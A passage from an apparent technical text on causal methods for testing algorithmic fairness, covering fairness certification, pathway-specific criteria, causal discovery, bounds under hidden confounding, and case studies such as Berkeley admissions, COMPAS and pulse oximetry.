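If trained networks keep failing, a developer could start training from a network that passes. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, begin with random parameters close to zero and use Fairify to check that the untrained network is fair. The starting networks for all six datasets passed, though this is an easy test for a network that has not learned anything yet. The checks took from 2.3 minutes, for a credit dataset with 201 regions, to 38.1 minutes, for a census dataset with 16,000 regions.

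The harder part is keeping the network fair while it learns. Zhang and Sun randomly change the protected attribute in the training records. With m groups, each record keeps its true value with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1)

and otherwise gets the value of another group, chosen at random. With two groups and γ = 0, the recorded sex is a coin flip and the network can learn nothing from it. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that, on average, training doesn't push the network towards treating the groups differently.

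They conclude that nobody needs to verify the finished network, which seems too strong. Their theorem establishes that an update is *expected* to preserve fairness, and the argument relies on a linear approximation for small updates. They also bound the probability of a large deviation, which more training data reduces but does not eliminate. A certificate for every possible file allows no exceptions, so a tool such as FairQuant would still need to check the finished network.

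### When the model never receives the attribute

All these methods change the entry for the protected attribute, so a model without that entry passes automatically. In the first hiring example, an exhaustive check for sex would certify the model that was retrained without the entry for sex, even if that model deducts 5 points for a female name.

A tester can check more pathways by changing other inputs. If the model receives a coded first name, the tester can treat the name as the protected attribute and certify that no change of name alters any decision. Changing the name and the entry for sex together would cover both pathways, although their effects might cancel each other out. The pathway through experience is harder to test because the tester would have to specify how many years of experience each woman would have had as a man, and the model's code doesn't contain that information.

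Biswas and Rajan allow looser matching, in which two people count as similar even if, for instance, their ages differ by up to five years. This makes the test stricter, but a model may fail it for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. A model that ignores race and rejects everyone under 30 would fail a test for race, because a 29-year-old of one race and a 31-year-old of another get different decisions.

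### From score to decision

Employers often turn a score into a decision with a cut-off, and a protected attribute can then affect the decision even if its average effect on the score is zero. In the model from the start of this section, all men score 10, half the women score 11 and the other half score 9, so the average effect of sex on the score is zero. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 11, it interviews half the women and none of the men. If it lowers the cut-off to 10, it interviews all the men and still only half the women. Being a woman raises the chance of an interview by 50 percentage points with the first cut-off and lowers it by 50 with the second.

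A pass gives more protection if it shows that sex changes no individual's score, because a single cut-off then can't reintroduce the effect. Separate cut-offs for women and men still can, as can a manager who sees both the score and the applicant's name.

A cut-off can also hide an effect. In the FairQuant example, applicants with interview marks of 4 and 5 all get a positive decision, but the network's output still depends on sex. If the employer raised the cut-off from 0 to 2, the ranges for both sexes would straddle it and the certificate would no longer hold. It would also no longer hold if the employer used the output to rank applicants. A certificate is therefore valid only for the output and cut-off that the tester checked.

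### The cost of allowing no effect

A decision rule can pass the test perfectly and still be one that nobody wants. Nilforoshan and colleagues study a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants. Each stakeholder values an admission by the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. The bonus differs between stakeholders and is zero for some. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another one that every stakeholder prefers.

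In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, the best policy under each of several causal fairness criteria produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy. The result was most extreme under counterfactual fairness and under the criterion that race must have no effect along the path from opportunities to test score to decision. Under either one, the college had to admit applicants by a lottery with equal chances for all.

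The criterion results in a lottery if applicants might have had any test score as members of the other group. The college knows only each applicant's race and test score, and the criterion applies to every group of people who share both. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance across the records they might have had in the other group. Since they might have had any score, the average includes every record in that group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group also has the maximum chance. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group that chance too.

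Under the general theorem, a decision may depend only on facts that the attribute doesn't affect along the chosen pathways. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no connection with age, it could admit people by age but not by test score. The theorem assumes that changing the attribute has some chance of turning anyone's record into any other record with the same unaffected facts. This condition fails if changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount. The college could then use test scores, with cut-offs for each group that differ by that amount. The condition also fails in the first hiring example, where being a woman reduces everyone's experience by exactly two years. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be exceptions.

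Their other theorem covers criteria that compare people in broader categories, such as everyone with similar grades. It makes these assumptions:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on how applicants rank within each group.
- Each group can contain applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' value to the college varies continuously, and a person's value in one group doesn't fix what it would be in the other.
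- There are finitely many categories, and at least two of them can contain members of every group.

For almost every population that meets these conditions, any policy that satisfies the path-specific criterion is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning, roughly, that a population drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

The reason is that the college has too few free choices to meet the criterion in every category. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that an undominated policy must use a cut-off within each group. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to set. The number of places ties one to the other, so satisfying the criterion in one category settles both. The college then has nothing left to adjust, and the criterion would hold in the next category only by coincidence. The theorem does not cover a criterion that limits only the average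 effect over the whole population, because such a criterion has a single category.

The theorem damages pathway criteria less than it may seem to, because it assumes that stakeholders care only about who is admitted. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to lower a person's chances through a biased test, even if the class turns out better, could accept the proof and still choose the dominated policy.

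The law may also rule out the alternatives that every stakeholder prefers, because an undominated policy may need a different cut-off for each racial group. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court held race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

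The size of the loss matters too. A college would lose a lot by admitting students by lottery, but a policy can be dominated by a negligible margin. The theorems also require the effect to be exactly zero, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's criterion lets the analyst set a tolerance. A college that has measured the effect of race through test scores can weigh it against the graduates and the diversity it would lose by reducing that effect, and then decide how much to reduce it.

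## Testing with a partly known causal graph

Most of the criteria and formulas described so far take the causal graph as given. But an employer's records list the values of variables, not which variables influence which. An analyst may not know the direction of an arrow, or may suspect that two variables share an unrecorded cause.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a survey measures people's confidence, work experience and professional contacts. Confidence might lead to experience, which leads to contacts; contacts might lead to experience, which leads to confidence; or experience might lead to both. All three causal graphs imply that confidence and contacts are correlated overall but independent among people with the same experience. Without further assumptions, the survey can't distinguish these graphs, however many people respond.

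A fourth graph, in which confidence and contacts are separate causes of experience, implies the opposite pattern, where the two are unrelated overall but correlated among people with the same experience. This is because a timid person with a long career probably built it through contacts. Statisticians call experience a collider in this graph and can detect it from data.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. They join the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes are not joined. Analysts draw the class as one graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs. Outside knowledge can turn a line into an arrow, which may determine the direction of other lines too. For example, if an analyst learns that confidence affects experience in the survey, then experience must affect contacts,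 because the reverse would make experience a collider, which is inconsistent with the data.

### Which variables the attribute affects

A variable is a descendant of the protected attribute if a chain of arrows leads to it from the attribute. A model that uses only non-descendants is counterfactually fair, as Kusner and colleagues proved. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, apply this result when the analyst knows only a class of graphs. They sort the other variables into three groups:

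- definite descendants, which the attribute affects in every graph of the class;
- definite non-descendants, which it affects in none;
- possible descendants, which it affects in some graphs but not in others.

A class can contain a huge number of graphs, so Zuo and colleagues prove a criterion that doesn't require listing them. To classify a variable T, the analyst looks for routes from the attribute to T that have no shortcuts and no arrow pointing back towards the attribute, and notes the attribute's neighbour at the start of each route. If there are no such routes, T is a definite non-descendant. T is a definite descendant if the attribute has an arrow to one of these neighbours, or if two of them are not joined. Two unjoined neighbours can't both point at the attribute, because that would create a new collider, so the attribute must point to at least one of them. The later arrows on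 that neighbour's route must then point towards T. In all other cases, T is a possible descendant.

If the attribute has no causes in the graph, the analyst can tell whether each other variable is its descendant. Every undirected edge at the attribute becomes an outgoing arrow, which determines the direction of the rest of the route. The analyst can then choose inputs for a counterfactually fair model as if the true graph were known.

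Zuo and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because education or salary can't cause a person's sex. It can still fail in a particular data set, as in the first hiring example, where region has an arrow to sex because of who applied. The result also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no correlations created by how people came to be in the data set.

In their simulations on random graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, they measured how much a prediction changed when they changed the attribute. The average change was 0.288 for a model with every input, 0.200 for one without the attribute and zero for one restricted to definite non-descendants. Not knowing some of the arrows raised the average prediction error moderately, from 1.065 for a model that used all the true non-descendants to 1.137 for the restricted model. The model with every input was much more accurate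 than both, with an average error of 0.621.

A tester can use the classification to show that a model is counterfactually fair, but not to show that it is unfair. A model that uses only definite non-descendants of the protected attribute is counterfactually fair, provided those inputs are classified correctly. A model that uses a definite descendant may also be counterfactually fair, because the effects of several inputs can cancel.

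### An unknown arrow between a qualification and a proxy

Knowing every descendant is not enough for a pathway test. Suppose a program scores applicants on their training certificates and their years of part-time work, and never receives their sex. The employer accepts certificates as a qualification. It treats part-time work as a proxy for sex, and forbids the pathway that runs from sex to part-time work and straight on to the score. The program computes

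score = 50 + 2 × certificates − 4 × part-time years

Applicants with more certificates have done less part-time work. Perhaps people with few certificates find only part-time jobs, or perhaps employers give part-time staff less training. If certificates affect part-time work, the equations might be:

- certificates = 6 − 2 × woman + noise
- part-time years = 6.5 − 0.5 × woman − 0.75 × certificates + noise

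If part-time work affects certificates, they might be:

- part-time years = 2 + woman + noise
- certificates = 7.5 − 1.25 × woman − 0.75 × part-time years + noise

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve, with variance 1 in the first equation of each pair and 0.4375 in the second. Both pairs then produce exactly the same data. Men average 6 certificates and 2 part-time years, and women average 4 and 3. The effects on the score are nevertheless different:

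| Pathway from sex to the score | If certificates affect part-time work | If part-time work affects certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Through part-time work only | +2 | −4 |
| Through certificates only | −4 | −2.5 |
| Through certificates, then part-time work | −6 | no such pathway |
| Through part-time work, then certificates | no such pathway | −1.5 |
| All pathways | −8 | −8 |

Sex has no causes in either graph, so certificates and part-time work are both definite descendants of sex. The total effect of being a woman is −8 points in both graphs, and the program fails counterfactual fairness. But the effect through the forbidden pathway is +2 points in one graph and −4 in the other.

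A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a different question. If the employer forbids every pathway that includes part-time work, the effect is −4 in one graph and −5.5 in the other, so the program fails whichever graph is right. If the class has few enough graphs, it therefore makes sense to compute the effect under each one and report the range. Dates on the certificates might also show which came first.

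Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, divide the gap between groups among paths that may contain lines of unknown direction. If such a line joins the attribute to a variable that affects the prediction, the path contributes to the gap whichever way the line points. That contribution is an effect of the attribute only if the arrow points away from the attribute. Otherwise the variable is a confounder, as region is in the first hiring example.

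### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms estimate a graph or a class of graphs from data. The PC algorithm connects every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that test as independent, either overall or among people who share other characteristics. FCI extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. GES and hill climbing search for a graph that fits the data well without too many arrows. LiNGAM can infer the directions of arrows from the distribution of the noise if effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

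Deleting the connection between two variables when they are independent is risky in an audit, because pathways with opposite effects can cancel out and make them independent. In the small scoring model used earlier to define direct and indirect effects, the effects of sex on the score through qualification, through the name and through the entry "woman" sum to zero. If the noise is normally distributed, sex and score are independent, and PC would delete the connection between them. The learned graph would then have no direct arrow from sex to the score, even though the program adds a point for the entry "woman".

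Background knowledge reduces the number of errors. In the 2024 workshop paper *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt used eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables. From each graph they drew 30 samples at each of three sizes, from 500 to 10,000 records. They ran the algorithms with and without two rules: no ordinary variable affects a protected attribute, and the outcome affects no other variable. The table gives correct and wrong arrows as a share of the number of true arrows.

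| Algorithm | Correct, without the rules | Correct, with them | Wrong, without the rules | Wrong, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

Even the best result, 73%, is low for a pathway test, because a pathway disappears if any one of its arrows is missing. If an algorithm finds each arrow 73% of the time, independently of the others, it finds a complete two-arrow pathway 53% of the time and a three-arrow pathway 39% of the time. Hill climbing detected only about 35% of the cases in which an attribute has opposing direct and indirect effects. A later article, *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Cohausz et al., 2025), also reports that background knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate and that this helps in assessing fairness.

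Different graphs can lead to different verdicts on the same data (*Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, 2024). In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a medical expert to help draw a graph for 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They then ran four discovery algorithms on the patients' records. The expert's graph had 27 connections, regardless of direction. LiNGAM found 10 of them and added 3 others, PC and FCI each found 7 and added 4, and GES found 6 and added 1.

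The researchers estimated effects under the expert's graph and under the one from FCI. The direct effect of sex on the risk of death changed from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals are weak evidence, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points. The graphs differ more clearly in the roles they give the variables. Several variables carried part of the indirect effect in the expert's graph, but only the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat did so in the FCI graph, where all the others counted towards the spurious part. If a regulator forbade indirect effects but accepted spurious ones, which of these variables fell under the ban would depend on the choice of graph.

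The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either, since it relied on one expert and contained loops, which the algorithms don't allow. The outcome was death, not a model's decision, so the study shows how an analysis can change but doesn't test whether any model discriminates.

*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, avoids the problem of an uncertain standard by using simulated data. The researchers used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, with an estimated effect of −0.572. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose a graph from the variables' names and descriptions, using three ways of asking and running each five times. They then estimated the effect of sex from 100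 simulated records and reached the wrong conclusion in 12 of the 15 runs.

The method with the most accurate graphs overall failed in all five runs. It used GPT-4o-mini to generate three complete graphs, merged the best two and edited the result. In four runs, sex had no outgoing arrows in the final graph, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. Omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume, one of 19 arrows, barely affected the accuracy score but removed the whole pathway. The editing step, which instructed the model to delete weakly justified arrows, improved accuracy on average but removed every arrow from sex in three of those four runs. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from July 2024, and the study didn't test stronger ones.

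Four algorithms that used the data instead of a language model did little better. Three found no path from sex to the test score. The fourth, GES, reached the right verdict, but the estimates behind it were wrong. Its graph had nine paths from sex to the score, and their absolute effects added up to about seven times the size of the true effect. The real path was among them but had the wrong sign, and the total effect was negative only because the paths' effects partly cancelled.

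### Predicting without a graph

FairPFN (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) is a neural network that makes predictions without being given a causal graph. The researchers trained it on data from about 1.5 million random structural causal models. Each synthetic data set included an outcome affected by a protected attribute, and the researchers recomputed that outcome for the same cases after removing every arrow that leaves the attribute. The network learned to predict the recomputed outcome from the original data. To use it, an analyst supplies a table of records and marks the protected column.

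The causal assumptions come from the synthetic models used in training. In these models, the attribute has two values and no causes, and sparse networks of simple functions with bell-shaped noise generate the other variables. If several models could explain a new data set, the trained network in effect averages over them, giving more weight to models that fit the data well and were common in training. If two models fit equally well, their weights depend only on how often the training program produced similar models. In the certificates example, no amount of data would change those weights.

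In the synthetic data, any systematic association between the attribute and another column comes from an effect of the attribute. The first hiring example differs because sex is correlated with region but doesn't affect it. FairPFN would probably treat the 3 points that come from region as an effect of sex. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that future versions should relax the assumption behind the synthetic data.

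FairPFN also removes the attribute's total effect rather than its effect along chosen pathways, so it could not keep the effect through certificates while removing the effect through part-time work. It produces predictions but no causal graph that an auditor could check, so at most an auditor could compare its predictions with a model's scores and investigate large differences.

### Bounds when a common cause is hidden

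The methods so far mostly deal with arrows between recorded variables. A hidden common cause can make an effect impossible to compute even if every arrow is known, but the data may still limit how large the effect could be.

Wu and colleagues calculate these limits by sorting people into types. If a decision is yes or no and depends on one yes-or-no input, there are four types: people who always get yes, people who always get no, people who get yes only with the input and people who get yes only without it. Whatever a hidden cause is, it can matter only by changing how common each combination of types is. Wu and colleagues therefore find the smallest and largest effects among all the mixtures of types that reproduce the recorded data. These bounds are the tightest possible for the given graph and data.

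Both the data and the effect are linear functions of the shares of each type, so linear programming can find the bounds. But the number of types can become too large, since two yes-or-no inputs give 16 types and ten give 2¹⁰²⁴. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by using types only for the variables that make the effect impossible to compute.

In the shortlisting example from the section on computing effects from data, 60% of men and 40% of women have experience. The employer shortlists 70% of experienced men and 30% of other men, which is 54% of men overall. With no hidden common causes, the indirect effect of being a woman, through experience, was −8 percentage points. Now suppose that something unrecorded, such as persistence, may affect both experience and the decision, but sex still shares no cause with either.

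The indirect effect compares 54% with the share of men the employer would shortlist if each man had the experience he would have had as a woman. If a man's experience would stay the same, so would the decision. If it would change, the records don't show what the employer would decide, because other men with that experience may differ from him in persistence. Every man's experience could even change, with the 60% who have experience losing it and the other 40% gaining it, which would match the women's 40%. The hypothetical shortlisting rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%, and the effect anything from −54 to +46 points.

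Further assumptions narrow the interval:

| Assumptions | Possible indirect effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The graph only | −54 to +46 |
| Being a woman never gives anyone more experience | −20 to +18 |
| As above, and experience never harms a man's chances | −20 to 0 |
| No hidden common cause | −8 |

Assuming that being a woman never adds experience, exactly 20% of men would lose theirs if they were women. At worst, the employer shortlists all of these men now and would shortlist none of them without experience, so the share of men shortlisted would fall by 20 points. At best, the employer would shortlist all of them without experience. Only 18% of men are both experienced and rejected, so at least 2% of men are in this group and already shortlisted, and the share would rise by at most 18 points.

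Three of the four intervals contain zero. An auditor can conclude that the data are compatible with either no effect through experience or a serious one, but not that the pathway is inactive or that the middle of an interval is the most likely value. More applications of the same kind wouldn't narrow the intervals, because the calculation already treats the percentages as exact. The auditor can still say that being a woman lowers the chance of being shortlisted by 18 points in total, so at least one pathway is active.

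Whether an interval contains zero is a poor rule for passing or failing a model. Wu and colleagues set a tolerance instead. A model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it on one side, and is otherwise undetermined. They tried this on census data, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. Four groups failed, one passed and three were undetermined. The interval for the group that passed, −3.6 to +9.8 points, contained zero, while the interval for one undetermined group, 0.1 to 15.9 points, was entirely above zero.

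Allowing for hidden causes can make the bounds on an effect too wide to be informative. In a simulation with a hidden common cause, Wu and colleagues bounded the effect along two pathways for people with particular records. All four intervals were 100 points wide and contained zero, although the true effects ranged from −9 to +15 points. In a second simulation, without a hidden cause, they bounded an average effect over the whole population between 17.7 and 18.4 points. The average is easier to bound, so the hidden cause doesn't explain the whole difference in width.

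*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) combines discovery and bounding. The method learns a class of graphs with FCI, removes those that conflict with background knowledge, and draws thousands of random models that fit the data. The middle 95% of the effects in these models form the reported interval. Its width comes partly from limited data and partly from differences between models that no data could distinguish. How the draws spread over these indistinguishable models depends on the analyst's prior, so cutting off the outer 5% can exclude effects that the data allow. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest effects among the draws to approximate the worst case.

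They applied the method to COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. For the indirect effect of sex, the interval in their main table runs from −2 to +17 percentage points, so it doesn't show whether there is one. For race, the direct and indirect effects are both exactly zero, with no uncertainty, because the graph has no chain of arrows from race to the score. The whole gap of about 25 points between African-American and other defendants therefore counts as spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim, in their analysis of COMPAS, assumed that race affects juvenile and prior offences. If the graph included those arrows, the indirect effect would no longer be zero by assumption.

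### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between allowing for any hidden cause, which may give bounds too wide to use, and assuming there is none, which may be too optimistic. The analyst assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden cause, computes the range of possible effects, and raises the limit until the conclusion changes.

In the shortlisting example, suppose again that being a woman never adds experience, and consider the 20% of men who would lose theirs. With no hidden cause, the employer would shortlist 70% of them with experience and 30% without it. Let d be the most, in percentage points, by which a hidden cause could change either rate. The indirect effect then lies between

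−0.2 × (40 + 2d) and −0.2 × (40 − 2d)

The effect is between −12 and −4 points if d is 10, and between −16 and 0 if d is 20. The finding that this pathway harms women therefore holds as long as the hidden cause changes each rate by less than 20 points. An auditor could judge whether 20 points is a lot by comparing it with the effects of recorded variables. If none of them changes the shortlisting rate by more than 5 points, a hidden cause would have to be about four times as strong as any of them to overturn the finding. That makes the finding more credible but doesn't prove it.

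Several papers develop versions for more complicated models. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) represents hidden causes as correlations between the noise terms. Its method starts with a model designed to be counterfactually fair if there is no hidden cause, and calculates how unfair the model could be as the correlations grow. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2024) is closer to a pathway test, because it bounds direct, indirect and spurious effects separately. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues, 2024) studies comparisons between groups rather than pathways. Across 14 standard data sets, it found that even small biases in the data could undermine the results.

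### What data can refute

Data can refute a causal graph mainly through its missing arrows. If a graph has no direct arrow from sex to the score and no hidden common causes, sex should not help predict the score among applicants with the same values of the score's direct causes. If enough data show that it does, the graph is wrong. An arrow in the graph is much harder to refute, because it allows an effect of any size, including a tiny one. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no independences, so no independence test can contradict it.

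An auditor should therefore ask for stronger evidence to delete an arrow from the protected attribute than to keep one. Many discovery methods do the reverse because they favour graphs with few arrows. The editing step that removed sex's arrows from the Alzheimer's graph is an example.

Experiments and dates can refute some of the causal directions assumed in a graph. If an employer assigns training places at random and the training has no effect on later part-time work, the arrow from certificates to part-time work is probably wrong, at least for that kind of training. Known directions can also reveal a hidden cause. Sex can't affect which region a person was born in, so a correlation between the two among applicants shows that something else links them, such as who chose to apply.

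Analysts can rarely confirm that there is no hidden common cause. An experiment that assigned experience at random could reveal one, if experience then affected shortlisting differently than it appears to in the records, but few employers could run it. Analysts have to use their judgement to decide how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be.

The assumption that being a woman never gives anyone more experience is only partly testable. Data would refute it if women had more experience than men on average. If they have less, as in the example, the assumption may be true, or being a woman may have given some people more experience and a larger number less. An auditor who relies on the assumption should say so and also report the interval without it, which in the example is −54 to +46 instead of −20 to +18.

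## Evidence from recorded decisions

Analysts have estimated pathway effects from real records of university admissions, pay and medical treatment. Each estimate depends on an assumed causal graph, and one part of each graph is especially doubtful.

### Berkeley admissions

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study but only 35% of the 4,321 women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, work through the figures for the six largest departments:

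| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.3% |

Women were 14 percentage points less likely to be admitted overall, although four of the six departments admitted a larger share of women than of men. The usual causal graph has arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission. With men as the reference group, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of being a woman of +7 points and an indirect effect, through department, of −14. With women as the reference group, the direct effect is about zero, because few women applied to department A, where their advantage over men was largest.

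Freedman and colleagues weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, which avoids having to choose men or women as the reference group. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference comes from department A, one of the six departments.

These figures show no sign of a direct effect against women, provided that no unrecorded variable affects both the choice of department and admission. That assumption could easily be wrong. State of residence might affect both, and the records contain no measure of qualifications. If only exceptionally well-qualified women applied to department A, they might have deserved an advantage of more than 20 points.

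The table doesn't show whether the indirect effect was fair. The researchers who first analysed the data, in 1975, blamed earlier socialisation and education, which they thought steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. But the table would look the same if some departments had discouraged women through their advertising, a reputation for hostility or lower pay for female graduate students, as they may have done. The university could also have cut funding for departments that attracted women, and a graph of individual applicants has no variable for that.

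### Pay and predicted reoffending

Plečko and Bareinboim analyse 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. In their graph, age, race and nationality are confounders. Marital and family status, education and information about the job are mediators. They estimate the parts of the gap as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the gap | Estimate |
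|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 ± $955 |

The direct and indirect effects are averages for the women in the data, and each combines a change from female to male with the reverse change. The three parts add up to $13,431, close to the rounded gap, so age, race and nationality appear to narrow the gap slightly.

Plečko and Bareinboim seem too quick to treat the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. If the data lack a mediator such as career breaks, the effect through that mediator is counted as direct, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this. The indirect effect is also hard to judge because it combines the effect through education, which an employer could probably defend as a criterion, with the effect through marital status, which would be much harder to defend.

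Plečko and Bareinboim use the COMPAS data on reoffending to show that closing the racial gap in predictions does not necessarily remove the effects that produce it. They trained new predictors with three standard methods designed to remove the gap. All three methods reduced it substantially, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained and partly offset one another. They also prove that, in linear models where the strengths of the arrows in the causal diagram are random, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects equal to zero.

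These predictors use only recorded variables, so no hidden cause can affect both a person's criminal record and the prediction. The link between race and the criminal record is the doubtful part of the graph. If police make more arrests in neighbourhoods where more non-white people live, part of the apparent effect of race on prior offences may be an effect of neighbourhood.

### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

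A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. It tends to overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin. Testing a sample of arterial blood is more accurate. If the oximeter shows 92% when the true figure is 86%, doctors may not realise that the patient needs more oxygen.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how far such errors influence invasive ventilation, in which a machine moves air through a tube in the patient's windpipe. The decision-makers were doctors rather than a program, but a program that used the same readings could pass on the same error. The assumed graph has five groups of variables:

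- race, which is Black or White;
- background (Z), meaning age, sex and two scores for the patient's health before intensive care;
- other measurements after admission (W), such as lactate, temperature and breathing rate;
- oxygen variables (V), meaning the oximeter reading, the arterial measurement and the difference between them;
- the outcome (Y), which is either whether the patient received ventilation or how long the first ventilation lasted.

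Race affects W, V and Y directly, and W also affects V and Y. With 1 for Black and 0 for White, the effect along the path from race through V to Y is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))]

The second term is the average outcome if patients were Black in every respect except that their oxygen variables were those of White patients with the same other measurements. W keeps its value for Black patients throughout, so it isn't a recanting witness.

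The researchers estimated the second term in three steps:

1. Among Black patients, predict the outcome from Z, W and V.
2. Among White patients, predict the result of step 1 from Z and W. This averages over the oxygen variables that White patients have.
3. Among Black patients, predict the result of step 2 from Z, and average these predictions over all patients.

Because any of these predictions could be wrong, the estimator corrects each step using that step's prediction errors. It weights the errors so that the patients resemble the mixture of groups in the formula. The remaining bias is a sum of terms, each the error in a prediction times the error in the matching weights. If, at every step, either the prediction or the weights are accurate, the bias is close to zero, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

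A few patients can get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the weights to average 1. In a test on 32,000 simulated records based on one of their datasets, rescaling reduced the standard error from 2.0 to 0.7 percentage points.

They then applied the method to two sets of real records:

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospitals across the United States | One hospital in Boston |
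| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| White and Black patients | About 31,000 and 4,000 | About 4,000 and 400 |
| Effect on the chance of ventilation, in percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Effect on the length of ventilation, in hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

On these estimates, the oxygen variables made doctors very slightly less likely to ventilate Black patients, but lengthened ventilation for those who received it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on other information when deciding whether to start ventilation. They also find that leaving out the other measurements, as earlier research did, can exaggerate the estimated effect or reverse its sign.

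The 95% intervals in brackets look far too narrow. The effect on the chance of ventilation in eICU is 0.21 points, much smaller than the standard error of 0.7 points in the simulated test, which used a similar number of records. The researchers report the average of 500 resamples of the data. If their intervals describe the precision of that average instead of the spread of the resamples, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 22, and all four would include zero after correction.

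The effect also isn't purely one of measurement error, because V includes the arterial measurement. The estimate therefore includes any difference in true oxygen levels between Black and White patients with similar other measurements. In both datasets, Black patients had longer ventilation when the oximeter showed 90% to 95% and was 10 to 20 points too high, which fits the proposed mechanism. But such readings are rare, so this result is based on few patients.

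The assumption most likely to fail is that W and V have no hidden common cause. Lung damage can raise a patient's breathing rate and lower blood oxygen, and the background scores may miss this damage because they describe health before intensive care. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would not be identifiable in that case. Their summary of the oxygen readings also stops when ventilation starts. The effect on duration would therefore exclude any later misreading that influenced when doctors removed the tube, unless the earlier readings already reflected it.

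### Comparing a complainant with two sets of neighbours

Someone who complains of discrimination needs evidence about her own case rather than an average over many cases. In situation testing, an analyst looks for such evidence in past decisions. If a bank rejected a woman's loan application, the analyst finds the women and the men whose files are most similar to hers, for example 15 of each, and compares the two groups' rejection rates.

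Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that men with similar files are the wrong comparison if being a woman has lowered her salary. Their method uses a structural causal model to work out the file she would have had as a man, and looks for men who resemble that file. The women in the comparison still resemble her actual file. If the share of rejections is p among the k women and q among the k men, the method flags a possible case when p − q is above zero. The case is statistically significant if

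p − q − 1.645 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / k)

is also above zero.

They tried both methods on the grades and test scores of 21,790 real applicants to American law schools. The admission rule was their own invention: it gave grades a weight of 60% and test scores 40%, and admitted 2.3% of applicants. In the assumed graph, race and sex affect grades and test scores, and there are no hidden common causes. With 15 neighbours in each group, the methods flagged these cases:

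| Attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 (0.9% of non-white applicants) | 256 (7.3%) |
| Sex | 77 (0.8% of women) | 78 (0.8%) |

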